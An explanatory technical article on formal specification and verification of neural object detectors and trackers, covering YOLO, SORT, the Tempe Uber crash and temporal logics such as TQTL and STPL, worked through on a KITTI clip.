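# Formal verification of learned object detection and tracking: specification languages, provable properties and limits

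## What do detectors and trackers output, and what is there to verify?

An object detector finds the objects in an image and outputs, for each one, a rectangle around it called a bounding box, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An object tracker works out which boxes in successive video frames belong to the same object and gives them one identifier. Today, neural networks usually produce this output, and automated cars, drones and mobile robots rely on it to know what is around them.

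Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement, rather than testing it on examples that may not be representative. The proof needs the requirement written in a formal language, as a specification, and this is hard to do for detectors. A sorting routine is easy to specify because it must return the same items in ascending order. But nobody can write a rule in terms of pixel values for "this image contains a pedestrian", which is why engineers train networks on labelled photographs. Work on verified perception therefore deals mostly with requirements weaker than correctness, for example that a detector should still report a box after a slight change in the image, or that it should not relabel a cyclist as a pedestrian between two frames.

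### One frame through a detector

YOLO is a family of detectors that process a whole image in a single pass of one network. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) presented the original version. Later detectors have long been more accurate, but the original's output is small enough to count.

The software first scales the frame to 448 by 448 pixels. The network divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. For each cell, the network computes two candidate boxes of five numbers each (horizontal and vertical position of the centre, width, height, confidence) and 20 class probabilities, one for each class in the dataset. The output therefore has 30 numbers per cell, or 1,470 per image, and includes 98 candidate boxes. The network returns all 98 boxes for every image, even when the image contains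 no objects. Ordinary code then determines how many objects the detector reports.

Redmon and colleagues trained the confidence value to combine two things, the probability that the box holds any object and the quality of its fit. They measured fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 1/3. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and disjoint boxes 0. The same shift lowers IoU more for small boxes than for large ones. A sideways shift of 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82 for a 100-pixel square but 0.33 for a 20-pixel square. A requirement that IoU be at least 0.5 is therefore far stricter for a distant pedestrian, whose box is small, than for a nearby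 car.

A box's score for a class is its confidence multiplied by the class probability. Post-processing first discards every candidate whose score is below a confidence threshold. Several candidates often cover the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box (usually of the same class) whose IoU with it exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring remaining box until none is left. With a limit of 0.5, NMS reduces two pedestrians walking side by side to one detection if their boxes have an IoU of 0.55, even if the network located both perfectly.

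*Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), a comparison of image-segmentation models, defines the output of non-maximum suppression (NMS) as a subset of the predictions in which no two overlap by more than the limit. The NMS loop enforces this for every possible image, so proving it requires no analysis of the network. Whether the remaining boxes sit on real objects depends on the network's millions of learned parameters. The hard cut-offs also complicate a proof, because a tiny change in a score can change the output. With a score threshold of 0.5, an object disappears when its score moves from 0.501 to 0.499.

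Current detectors keep this outline with larger numbers. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with two alternative output stages. The dense stage produces 8,400 candidates, each with four box coordinates and one score per class, and needs NMS. The default stage is trained to give a single prediction per object and returns at most 300 detections without NMS, usually at slightly lower accuracy. Most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS, according to the paper, and YOLO26 falls back to the dense stage when exported to some hardware platforms. Anyone verifying the detector therefore has to find out which stage the vehicle runs.

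### From boxes to tracks

Most trackers take the detector's boxes as given and link them across frames, a scheme called tracking by detection. Adžemović's survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) finds that this scheme is still dominant. Its standard minimal example is SORT, from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016).

SORT stores seven numbers for each track: the box's centre (two coordinates), area and aspect ratio, and the speeds at which the centre and area change. When a new frame arrives, a Kalman filter predicts each track's new box, assuming constant velocity. This classical estimation method also keeps a measure of each estimate's uncertainty. When a detection is available, the filter corrects the prediction towards it, with a larger correction the more uncertain the prediction is relative to the measurement. If the filter predicts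 a centre at pixel 210, the detector reports 216 and both are equally uncertain, the new estimate is 213.

Data association, the step between prediction and correction, decides which detection belongs to which track. SORT computes the IoU of every predicted box with every detected box, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total IoU. Suppose track A has an IoU of 0.6 with detection 1 and 0.5 with detection 2, while track B has 0.5 and 0.04. The algorithm assigns detection 2 to A and detection 1 to B, because that pairing totals 1.0 and the alternative totals 0.64. SORT then rejects any pair whose IoU is below a minimum.

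A detection that matches no track starts a new one, which remains tentative until further detections confirm it. A track that matches no detection continues along its predicted motion, and SORT deletes it after a set number of missed frames. Bewley and colleagues set that number to one, so a pedestrian who disappears behind a lamp post can get a new identifier on reappearing. The successor tracker in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) keeps established tracks longer, deleting them only when they exceed a maximum age without a match. It deletes a new track that misses a match in its first three frames.

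The identifiers are thus also estimates. Two tracks can swap objects (an identity switch), and detection errors carry over into the tracks. When Bewley and colleagues kept the same tracker but replaced an older pedestrian detector with a neural one, the tracker's accuracy score on the validation videos rose from 15.1 to 34.0.

The pipeline outputs an object stream, a sequence of time-stamped frames that each list objects and their attributes. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, give an example from the KITTI driving dataset in which the frame recorded at 0.04 seconds has three objects, and the one with identifier 2 has the class cyclist with probability 0.57. Requirements over time refer to entries of this kind, so a program can check them without using the pixels.

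### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed from the vehicle's data what the software had made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
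| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software failed to predict her path correctly because of a design choice described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions to predict its path. After each change, it treated the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no history, and predicted that she would either stay still or move as objects of the new class usually do. The software never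 classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Perception was one of several failures that contributed to the crash. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay braking for one second. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variants Volvo simulated. The safety operator was looking down while a television programme streamed on her phone, and the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. After the accident, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

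### Why average precision is not enough

Detectors are usually measured by average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct if its class matches that of a human-labelled box, the ground truth, and its IoU with that box reaches a chosen limit. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP summarises this trade-off in one number, which benchmarks average over classes. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

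Shuffling the frames of a video doesn't change its AP, because the calculation treats every frame as a separate image. A flickering class label therefore counts only as a few wrong detections. Recall doesn't depend on when the misses occur either. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 1,000 frames at 25 frames per second and the detector misses her in 25 of them. Recall for her is 97.5% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. A tracker that tolerates short gaps can bridge scattered misses, but if they are consecutive, a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres without detecting her.

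Tracking metrics are computed across frames. MOTA, the most common older one, adds up false detections, missed detections and identity switches, divides the total by the number of labelled boxes and subtracts the result from 1. But Adžemović points out that detection errors dominate it and that it ignores when in a track a switch happens. All these figures are also averages over one dataset, so they help in choosing between two detectors but don't establish whether a particular bad sequence can occur.

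### Requirements over time

Temporal logic extends "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" with operators on sequences, four of which are basic. "Always p" holds at a frame if p is true there and in every later frame. "Eventually p" holds if p is true there or in some later frame. "Next p" holds if p is true in the following frame. "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true in every frame before that.

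Hekmatnejad and colleagues show a six-frame clip, 0.2 seconds long, in which a cyclist is classified as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third. At the first frame, "always cyclist" is false, while "eventually pedestrian", "next cyclist" and "cyclist until pedestrian" are true. At the second frame, "next cyclist" is false because the class changes in the third.

The definitions must account for the fact that recordings end. "Eventually" must be satisfied by the last frame. "Next" has nothing to refer to in the last frame, so a convention must fix its value. Under the definition above, "keeps its class until it disappears" is false for any object still in view when the recording ends, even if the object kept its class throughout. A weaker "until", which is also true if p holds through the last frame, avoids this.

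With the Tempe crash in mind, the same group proposes that a newly detected object should receive a class within one second and then not change class until it disappears. This requirement can be formalised in two ways. A lenient formula allows the class to change during the first second, provided that it has settled by then, while a strict one forbids any change after the first class is assigned. The KITTI clip satisfies the lenient formula (with the weak "until") but not the strict one. Hekmatnejad and colleagues count the clip as a violation, so they evidently intend the strict formula. The Tempe data violate the strict formula 5.2 seconds before impact and the lenient one 4.2 seconds before impact, which is still three seconds before the software recognised an emergency.

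These verdicts assume that the woman kept one identifier throughout. If the tracker had opened a new track each time her label changed, each track would have had a constant class and both formulas would have held. They would also have held if the software had labelled her a vehicle throughout. Logics built for perception, such as Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), can express many more properties, including the overlap of boxes between frames.

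### Four kinds of check

Claims that a perception system has been "verified" differ mainly in the set of inputs over which the formula should hold, which the formula alone does not determine.

Monitoring checks whether one given object stream satisfies the formula, and its verdict applies only to that stream. It takes little computation and is widely applicable because it needs only the output, not access to the network.

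In falsification, a search program generates many inputs, typically images or simulated traffic scenes, and looks for one on which the system violates the formula. Finding one proves that the system can violate the formula. A good search that finds none may be reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no violation exists.

Verification in the strict sense means proving that the network's output satisfies the requirement for every input in a stated set X. The set can be as small as one photograph and its variants in which each colour value changes by at most one step out of 255. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has up to 3 to the power of 1,228,800 such variants, too many to test one by one. The verifier therefore has to handle them all at once, for example by bound propagation, which computes ranges for every value inside the network.

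Under a statistical guarantee, an input drawn at random from some distribution satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. If 300 independently drawn scenes contain no violations, the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Neighbouring video frames do not count as independent draws because they are nearly identical. The guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes, for example from summer scenes to snowy ones.

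Strict verification gives the strongest guarantee of the four on the set of inputs it covers, but the four should not be ranked on a single scale. A proof about one photograph covers a vast number of images, but a camera will record almost none of them, and the proof does not extend to the next photograph. A statistical guarantee applies to the traffic the vehicle meets, but allows a share of failures there.

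A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it decides every query given enough time. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, the annual competition for such tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

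Sound verifiers are often incomplete because they work with ranges that are slightly too wide. Suppose a pedestrian's score never drops below 0.55 on the input set and the requirement is 0.5. If the verifier can only establish that the score stays above 0.45, it has to return "unknown", although the property is true. Splitting the input set into parts and treating each separately narrows the ranges but requires more computation. PyRAT, one of the competing tools, is complete in this way for networks built on the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. However, this kind of completeness does not guarantee an answer within a given time. The competition stops every query at a fixed time limit, and a complete tool that reaches the limit scores zero, just like an incomplete tool that returns "unknown".

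## Which logics describe detections and tracks over time?

Engineers who test control systems often write requirements over time in Signal Temporal Logic (STL). STL describes a system whose state is a fixed list of signals, such as a car's speed, its steering angle and its distance from the car ahead. Its basic statements are inequalities on these signals, and temporal operators with time limits combine them. For example, "whenever the gap is below 10 metres, the speed drops below 5 metres per second within 2 seconds" becomes

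□(gap < 10 → ◇[0,2] speed < 5)

where □ stands for "always", → for "if … then" and ◇[0,2] for "eventually, between 0 and 2 seconds from now".

An object stream has no fixed list of signals because the number of objects can change from frame to frame. The six frames of the KITTI clip from the previous section contain 4, 3, 3, 5, 2 and 3 objects. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) notes that STL works if the number of objects is fixed, because each object can then have its own signals, but that it cannot handle arbitrarily many objects per frame. If an engineer reserves signals for five objects, the requirement "every confidence stays above 0.5" needs five copies, and a requirement on pairs of objects needs ten. A sixth object would go unchecked, and in a frame with two objects, three sets of signals would have no meaningful value.

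STL also cannot store a value for later comparison. It would need to do so to express "the confidence never falls more than 10% below its value when the object first appeared", because the time of first appearance differs between objects.

### Quantifying over objects and storing a time

According to Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and their co-authors, the first logic made for detections and tracks over time was Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and others introduced in 2018. TQTL adds two constructs to ordinary temporal logic.

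A logic for detections can quantify over the objects in a frame. ∀id means "for every object in the current frame", and ∃id means "for some object in the current frame". C(id) is the object's class and P(id) its confidence. The formula □∀id. P(id) > 0.5 then requires every object in every frame to have confidence above 0.5, however many objects there are.

The other is the freeze operator, written "x." in front of a formula, which stores the current frame under the name x. In later frames, τ − x is the time since then in seconds, and F − x is the number of frames. The combined form ∀id@x picks each object in turn and also stores the frame, so that C(id) and P(id) continue to refer to the object as it was in that frame.

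Skysong Innovations, the technology-transfer company of Arizona State University, gives a typical requirement in plain words: if a label "cyclist" has a probability above 70%, it must not fall below 60% in the next five frames. In TQTL this is

□ ∀id₁@x. ((C(id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(id₁) > 0.7) → □(F − x ≤ 5 → ∀id₂. (id₂ = id₁ → P(id₂) ≥ 0.6)))

The formula needs two variables to follow one cyclist, id₁ for the cyclist in the stored frame and id₂ for an object in a later frame. The condition id₂ = id₁ tests whether their identifiers match. The KITTI clip violates the formula because the detector gives object 2 a cyclist probability of 0.75 in frame 0 but only 0.57 in frame 1.

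The freeze operator also replaces STL's time bounds, so ◇[a,b] φ becomes x.◇(a ≤ τ − x ≤ b ∧ φ), and □[a,b] φ becomes x.□(a ≤ τ − x ≤ b → φ). The second formula uses → because ∧ would require every remaining frame of the recording to lie inside the interval, which is false for any long recording.

Stored values make it possible to compare an object with its own past. Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise the requirement that no object's class probability may drop by more than 10% within two seconds, unless the frame rate falls below 10 per second during the first of them. Object 2 violates this twice, when its probability goes from 0.75 to 0.57 and later from 0.80 to 0.62. They consider the formula too strict because it starts a new comparison in every frame. An object with probabilities 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 violates it only because of the good value in the middle. Their remedy is to apply the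 test only to objects that were absent from the previous frame:

⊙w ∀id₃. id₁ ≠ id₃

Here ⊙w means "in the previous frame, if there was one". The same condition reappears below wherever a requirement concerns newly detected objects.

### Adding geometry

TQTL cannot express overlap or occlusion. Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL) extends it by treating each bounding box as a set of points. STQL formulas can take unions, intersections and complements of boxes, compare their areas, and measure distances between their centres or edges.

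Balakrishnan and colleagues use STQL to require smooth trajectories: each box must share at least 30% of its area with the same object's box in the previous frame. Written with ⊙ for "in the previous frame", their formula is

∀id₁@f₁. ⊙ ∃id₂@f₂. (id₁ = id₂ → overlap(id₁, id₂) ≥ 0.3)

The formula is much weaker than the sentence it translates. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so any object in the previous frame with a different identifier can serve as id₂. In a scene with two cars, one of them could therefore jump across the image without violating the formula. Replacing → with ∧ would rule this out, but every newly detected object would then be a violation. Keeping → and replacing ∃ with ∀ probably gives the intended meaning, since a new object has no earlier box to be compared with.

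Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) goes further than STQL by also applying temporal operators to regions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues built it by joining TQTL to S4u, a logic for reasoning about sets of points in space. STPL has two kinds of expression. A **spatial term** denotes a region, for example the part of the image that two boxes share. A **formula** is true or false. The grammar for spatial terms, with T for any term, is

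T ::= σ(id) | T̄ | T ⊓ T | I T | T Uˢ T | ○ˢ T

and the main rules for formulas, with φ for any formula, are

φ ::= ⊤ | x.φ | ∃id@x.φ | ∃id.φ | id = id | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | τ − x ~ t | F − x ~ n | ○φ | φ U φ | ⊙φ | φ S φ | Θ | A | ∃ₛ T

Each alternative between vertical bars is one way to build an expression.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ(id) | the region inside the object's box |
| T̄, T ⊓ T | everything outside a region; the part common to two regions |
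| I T | the region without its boundary |
| ○ˢ T, T Uˢ T | the region in the next frame; "until" applied to regions |
| ⊤, ¬, ∨ | true, not, or |
| ○φ, φ U φ | next, until |
| ⊙φ, φ S φ | previous, since (the counterparts for the past) |
| τ − x ~ t, F − x ~ n | comparisons of elapsed time or frames with a constant |
| Θ | comparisons of class, confidence, position or distance |
| A | comparisons of areas |
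| ∃ₛ T | the region T contains at least one point |

The remaining operators are abbreviations, with ◇φ standing for ⊤ U φ, □φ for ¬◇¬φ, and ∀id. φ for ¬∃id. ¬φ. The comparisons under Θ and A can also specify which objects a requirement covers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether a classifier should be correct for every object within lidar range or for every object above a certain size in pixels. A car maker that buys a detector from a supplier has to settle this before either company can test the detector.

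The definitions of "until" for formulas and for regions have the same structure. At frame i,

φ₁ U φ₂ = OR over frames j ≥ i of (φ₂ at j AND φ₁ at every frame from i to j − 1)

T₁ Uˢ T₂ = UNION over frames j ≥ i of (T₂ at j ∩ T₁ at every frame from i to j − 1)

Two simpler operators are derived from the spatial "until". ◇ˢT is the union of T over all frames from now on, and □ˢT is the intersection. In the first four frames of the KITTI clip, the box of the car with identifier 1 hardly moves, and □ˢσ(1) over those frames is the rectangle of 155 by 114 pixels that the box covers in all four. □ˢσ(1) becomes a formula only when ∃ₛ precedes it, and ∃ₛ□ˢσ(1) is true here because the rectangle is not empty.

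The order of the operators changes a formula's meaning. □∃ₛσ(id) is true if the object has a box in every frame. ∃ₛ□ˢσ(id) is true only if at least one point of the image lies inside the box in every frame. A cyclist who rides from the left edge of the image to the right satisfies the first formula but not the second.

The suffix @x also determines which box the region term σ(id) denotes. After ∀id@x, σ(id) is the object's box in the stored frame and stays fixed, whereas after a plain ∀id it is the object's box in the frame where the formula is being evaluated.

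### "Gets a class within one second and then keeps it"

The strict reading of this requirement, described in the previous section, forbids an object's class from changing after it is first assigned. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write this reading in STPL as follows, where classes are numbers and 0 means that the object has no class yet.

□ ∀id₁@x. ((C(id₁) = 0 → Assigned) ∧ (C(id₁) > 0 → Kept))

Assigned = ◇(τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂ ∧ C(id₂) > 0))

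Kept = □∀id₃. ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ id₃ = id₁) → C(id₃) = C(id₁))

The network SqueezeDet produced the following detections on the KITTI clip. The numbers are the left and right edges of each box in pixels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added the identifiers by hand.

| Frame | Time (s) | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | car, 58–220 | cyclist, 479–690 | pedestrian, 522–632 | pedestrian, 861–954 | |
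| 1 | 0.04 | car, 61–217 | cyclist, 493–699 | pedestrian, 877–972 | | |
| 2 | 0.08 | car, 58–220 | pedestrian, 511–724 | pedestrian, 911–1001 | | |
| 3 | 0.12 | car, 56–216 | cyclist, 493–705 | pedestrian, 541–649 | car, 926–1004 | pedestrian, 938–998 |
| 4 | 0.16 | car, 53–217 | pedestrian, 551–658 | | | |
| 5 | 0.20 | car, 52–216 | cyclist, 506–695 | pedestrian, 552–669 | | |

The outer □ covers every frame, starting with frame 0. At frame 0, the quantifier picks objects 1 to 4 in turn and stores x = 0. All four have a class, so C(id₁) = 0 is false and the first implication is true for each of them, which leaves only Kept to check.

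For object 1, the stored class is car. The object has the class car in frames 1 to 5, so Kept is true.

For object 2, the stored class is cyclist, and the class in frame 1 is still cyclist. In frame 2, F − x is 2 and the identifiers match, so the condition of the implication holds, but the class is now pedestrian. The implication is therefore false, which makes Kept, the statement about all objects and the whole formula false too. The violation occurs 0.08 seconds into the clip.

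Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that a less demanding requirement could be the right class in four out of five frames. Object 2 would fail that as well, because it is classified as a cyclist in only three of the first five frames and three of the last five.

The formula treats disappearance inconsistently. Kept places no demand on frames from which the object is absent, as "until it disappears" suggests. But Assigned contains □∃id₂, which requires the object to be present with a class in every remaining frame of the recording. An object that gets its class after half a second and leaves the picture three seconds later therefore violates the formula, although it meets the requirement in English. A shorter version avoids this:

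Assigned = ◇(τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ ∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂ ∧ C(id₂) > 0))

This is enough because the outer □ applies Kept from the frame where the class first appears. The difference cannot show up in the KITTI clip because SqueezeDet gives every object a class immediately.

### A box that overlaps itself

If the camera records enough frames per second, an object's box should overlap its own earlier position. The most compact formula for this uses a region that persists over time:

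□ ∀id. ∃ₛ □ˢ[0,3] σ(id)

The interval [0,3] counts frames, so every object's box must share a point with its boxes in the next three frames. Object 1 passes at frame 0 because its boxes share the rectangle of 155 by 114 pixels. Object 3 fails because its box ends at pixel 632 in frame 0 and begins at pixel 877 in frame 1. Object 4 is missing from frame 1, so if a missing object counts as an empty region, the intersection is empty and the object fails. Under that convention, the formula also prohibits any object from leaving the picture within three frames.

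A second version measures how much area the boxes share, and ignores absent objects. It requires that the box of a newly detected car in each of the next three frames has at least 10% of its area in common with the first box:

□ ∀id₁@x. ((C(id₁) = car ∧ ⊙w∀id₃. id₁ ≠ id₃) → □(1 ≤ F − x ≤ 3 → ∀id₂. (id₁ = id₂ → Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.1 × Area(σ(id₂)))))

For object 1 the shares are 100%, 94% and 89%. Object 4 is a car when it reappears in frame 3, but it is absent afterwards, so there is no later box to compare. The clip therefore satisfies the formula, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues report, although the formula they print lacks the condition C(id₁) = car. Without that condition the clip would violate the formula, because object 3 is new in frame 0 and its next box does not overlap its first.

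If a box keeps a constant size and moves sideways, requiring at least 10% overlap after three frames limits its speed to 30% of its width per frame. A distant pedestrian with a narrow box reaches this limit at a much lower speed in the image than a nearby car. The formula doesn't need ground truth, so an engineer can apply it to any recording.

### Correct identifiers as an assumption

Most of these formulas rely on id₁ = id₂ to find the same object in another frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a tracker gives each object one unique identifier in all frames. Their own example doesn't meet this assumption because, as they note, some objects in the clip are not tracked correctly.

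The problem is clearest with identifier 3, which belongs to a second box on the cyclist in frame 0, to a pedestrian on the right in frames 1 and 2, and to the second box on the cyclist again in frame 3. That pedestrian has identifiers 4, 3, 3 and 5 in frames 0 to 3.

These mistakes affect the verdicts, because a formula that compares classes under one identifier cannot distinguish a classifier's mistakes from a tracker's. Object 2's change from cyclist to pedestrian in frame 2 is a real classification error, since the boxes before and after the change have an IoU of 0.76. In frame 4 object 2 becomes a pedestrian for the second time, but its new box has an IoU of only 0.43 with its previous box and 0.82 with object 3's, so the identifier has probably moved to another box whose class did not change. Object 4 also violates the formula by turning from a pedestrian into a car, and there too the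 identifier had passed to another box.

The opposite error hides violations. As with the Tempe data in the previous section, a tracker that opens a new track whenever the label changes satisfies the class requirement. STPL also cannot directly express "each person keeps one identifier" over tracker output alone, because only the identifier shows which detections in the stream belong to the same person. Hekmatnejad and colleagues say that dropping the assumption would require probabilistic reasoning, which they leave out. STPL can still check whether positions are plausible. For instance, the overlap formula without the restriction to cars catches object 3's jump of more than 300 pixels in 0.04 seconds.

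They also suggest replacing identifier matching with a rule that two detections are the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. This may work for requirements about confidence or position if the frame rate is high enough. It fails for the class-change requirement, because an object whose class changes no longer counts as the same object. Dropping the condition on classes doesn't help. In frame 0 the second box on the cyclist has the label pedestrian, and in frame 1 the cyclist's main box covers the same place. The formula would report a class change, although neither label had changed.

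Quantifiers cover only the objects in the stream. A requirement that begins with □∀id is true if every frame is empty, so a detector that never reports anything would satisfy both the class-change formula and the overlap formulas. For most of their examples, Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the detector always detects objects. To express a missed detection, a formula must refer to something other than the detector's current output, such as the previous frame, a second sensor or human labels.

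### Patterns without identities

Anyone searching a large archive of recordings may only want to find a kind of scene, and the identity of the objects then matters less. Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions*, adapt the regular expressions that programmers use for text search. In text, "ab*" matches an a followed by any number of b's. In a spatial regular expression, each letter is replaced by a condition on one frame:

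Q ::= φ | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₁ · Q₂ | Q*

where the bar between Q₁ and Q₂ is part of the language and means "either". The dot means "followed by", and the star means "repeated any number of times, including none". The condition φ can name a class or other attribute, and can compare regions or the results of calculations on them. It can use "not", "and" and "or". A car in at least three consecutive frames is car · car · car · car*. A pedestrian's box that overlaps a car's for two frames is ∃ₛ(pedestrian ⊓ car) · ∃ₛ(pedestrian ⊓ car).

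Such a query returns the stretches of the recording that match it, whereas an STPL formula yields a verdict on the stream. The query cyclist · ¬cyclist · cyclist finds the flickering label in the KITTI clip without using identifiers, matching frames 1 to 3 and frames 3 to 5. But it would also match a scene where one cyclist rides out of view and another arrives a frame later. Variables in this language apply within a single frame, so a query cannot specify that an object in the third frame is the same one as in the first. Anderson and colleagues designed it this way because someone searching for a scene doesn't know the identifiers in advance.

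### Formulas about the past

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, choose a more general language, first-order logic with operators for the past. Its building blocks are predicates on events, and an engineer can introduce whichever ones the system needs. If det(id, c) means that the current frame contains an object with identifier id and class c, the second half of the class-change requirement becomes

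□ ∀id ∀c ∀d. ((det(id, c) ∧ P det(id, d)) → c = d)

where P means "now or at some earlier time". Variables here can stand for any values, including classes, coordinates and times, so d carries the earlier class forward and the formula needs no freeze operator. In the KITTI clip it is false at frame 2, where object 2 is a pedestrian and has previously been a cyclist.

Apart from the □ in front, the formulas refer only to the present and the past. A monitor can therefore give a final verdict on each frame when it arrives. Requirements with an open-ended "eventually" do not fit this form, but Bensalem and colleagues argue that a fixed deadline can often replace the "eventually", as in "every request receives an acknowledgement within 10 milliseconds".

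Translating English requirements into formulas remains a source of error in this language too. One of their examples in English requires that, if the car is not stopped, no stop sign has been identified in the last 0.3 seconds, so a car that is moving when it identifies a sign violates the requirement. The formula beside it is false if the car has kept moving since it identified a sign *more* than 0.3 seconds ago, which gives the car 0.3 seconds to stop.

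Bensalem and colleagues also write requirements on missed detections, by letting one variable range over the real objects in the world and another over the detected ones. If y is a pedestrian within a given distance of the car, the detector must report a pedestrian z at nearly the same position. Built on this, a second formula prohibits more than one miss in X consecutive frames:

□(¬ok → the detection was ok in each of the previous X − 1 frames)

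With X = 5, the formula accepts evenly scattered misses and rejects 25 consecutive ones, although the two cases had equal recall in the previous section. However, a monitor can evaluate the formula only with a list of the real pedestrians, which is available in simulation and labelled recordings but not during live driving. STPL can express comparable requirements if the object stream includes the human labels as well as the detections.

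### Properties of traffic scenes

The rules of the road refer to lanes, junctions and right of way as well as to boxes. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2024), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, represent each moment as a scene graph, a network whose nodes are entities such as vehicles and lanes and whose links are relations such as "is in" or "too close". Their framework extracts these graphs from sensor data. A query then selects a set of nodes, and a comparison turns the set into a statement that is true or false. For example,

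tooClose = (size of relSet(ego, "too close")) > 0

is true if the automated car, called ego, is too close to anything. Ordinary temporal logic combines such statements over time.

Toledo and colleagues monitored three leading systems from the public leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. On average, the systems violated 71% of the properties in at least one test. This figure does not measure how often they violated each property.

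Converting sets of objects into true or false discards the objects' identities. *Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo et al., 2025) illustrates this with Virginia's rule against following another vehicle too closely. If following means being too close for two frames in a row, the formula is □¬(tooClose ∧ ○tooClose). An ego vehicle that is too close to a van in one frame, changes lanes, and is too close to a car in the next violates this formula even though it followed neither vehicle. The paper's language, SceneFlow, keeps a name e attached to one vehicle across frames, so ¬(tooCloseTo(e) ∧ ○tooCloseTo(e)) is violated only if the ego vehicle is too close to the same vehicle in both frames.

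To find out how often this matters, they reviewed all 207 sections of the Virginia code and found 114 that apply to automated vehicles. The earlier language can express 87 of these, and SceneFlow can express 110. They also monitored three automated driving systems in 30 test runs and counted more than 40 violations of properties about relations that change over time, including 34 failures to yield correctly at intersections.

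These results concern driving behaviour and depend on correct perception. *Scene Flow Specifications* states that both approaches require the graph to contain the relevant entities and relations with sufficient accuracy, and that SceneFlow also requires them to be tracked over time. If the detector misses the van, the graph has no van and the monitor reports no violation. Because it relies on tracking, SceneFlow makes the same assumption about identifiers as STPL. The earlier scene-graph language avoids this assumption but produces false alarms as a result.

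The table compares the languages on four requirements. "Fixed list" means that the engineer must decide the number of objects in advance.

| Language | Every object's confidence stays above 0.5 | An object keeps its class | No pedestrian's box overlaps a car's | A box overlaps itself in the next frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | fixed list | fixed list | fixed list | no |
| TQTL | yes | yes | no | no |
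| STQL | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| STPL | yes | yes | yes | yes, also as one region over many frames |
| Spatial regular expressions | yes | no | yes | no |
| First-order past-time logic | yes | yes | yes, by arithmetic on coordinates | yes, by arithmetic on coordinates |
| Scene graphs (Toledo and colleagues) | yes, if the graph stores confidence | no | if the graph has an overlap relation | no |
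| SceneFlow | yes, if the graph stores confidence | yes | if the graph has an overlap relation | no built-in operator |

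## How are these formulas checked on video, and what have the checks found?

A monitoring program can run offline on a complete recording or online as the frames arrive. Offline monitoring is simpler because the program already has every frame that "always" and "eventually" refer to.

### Working backwards through a recording

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote an open-source tool that monitors STPL formulas offline. It splits each formula into a tree whose leaves are simple comparisons, such as C(id₃) = C(id₁). It then evaluates the leaves and combines their values up the tree to get the value of the whole formula.

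It processes the frames from last to first, because the value of a temporal operator in one frame follows from its value in the next:

□φ at frame i = (φ at i) AND (□φ at i + 1)

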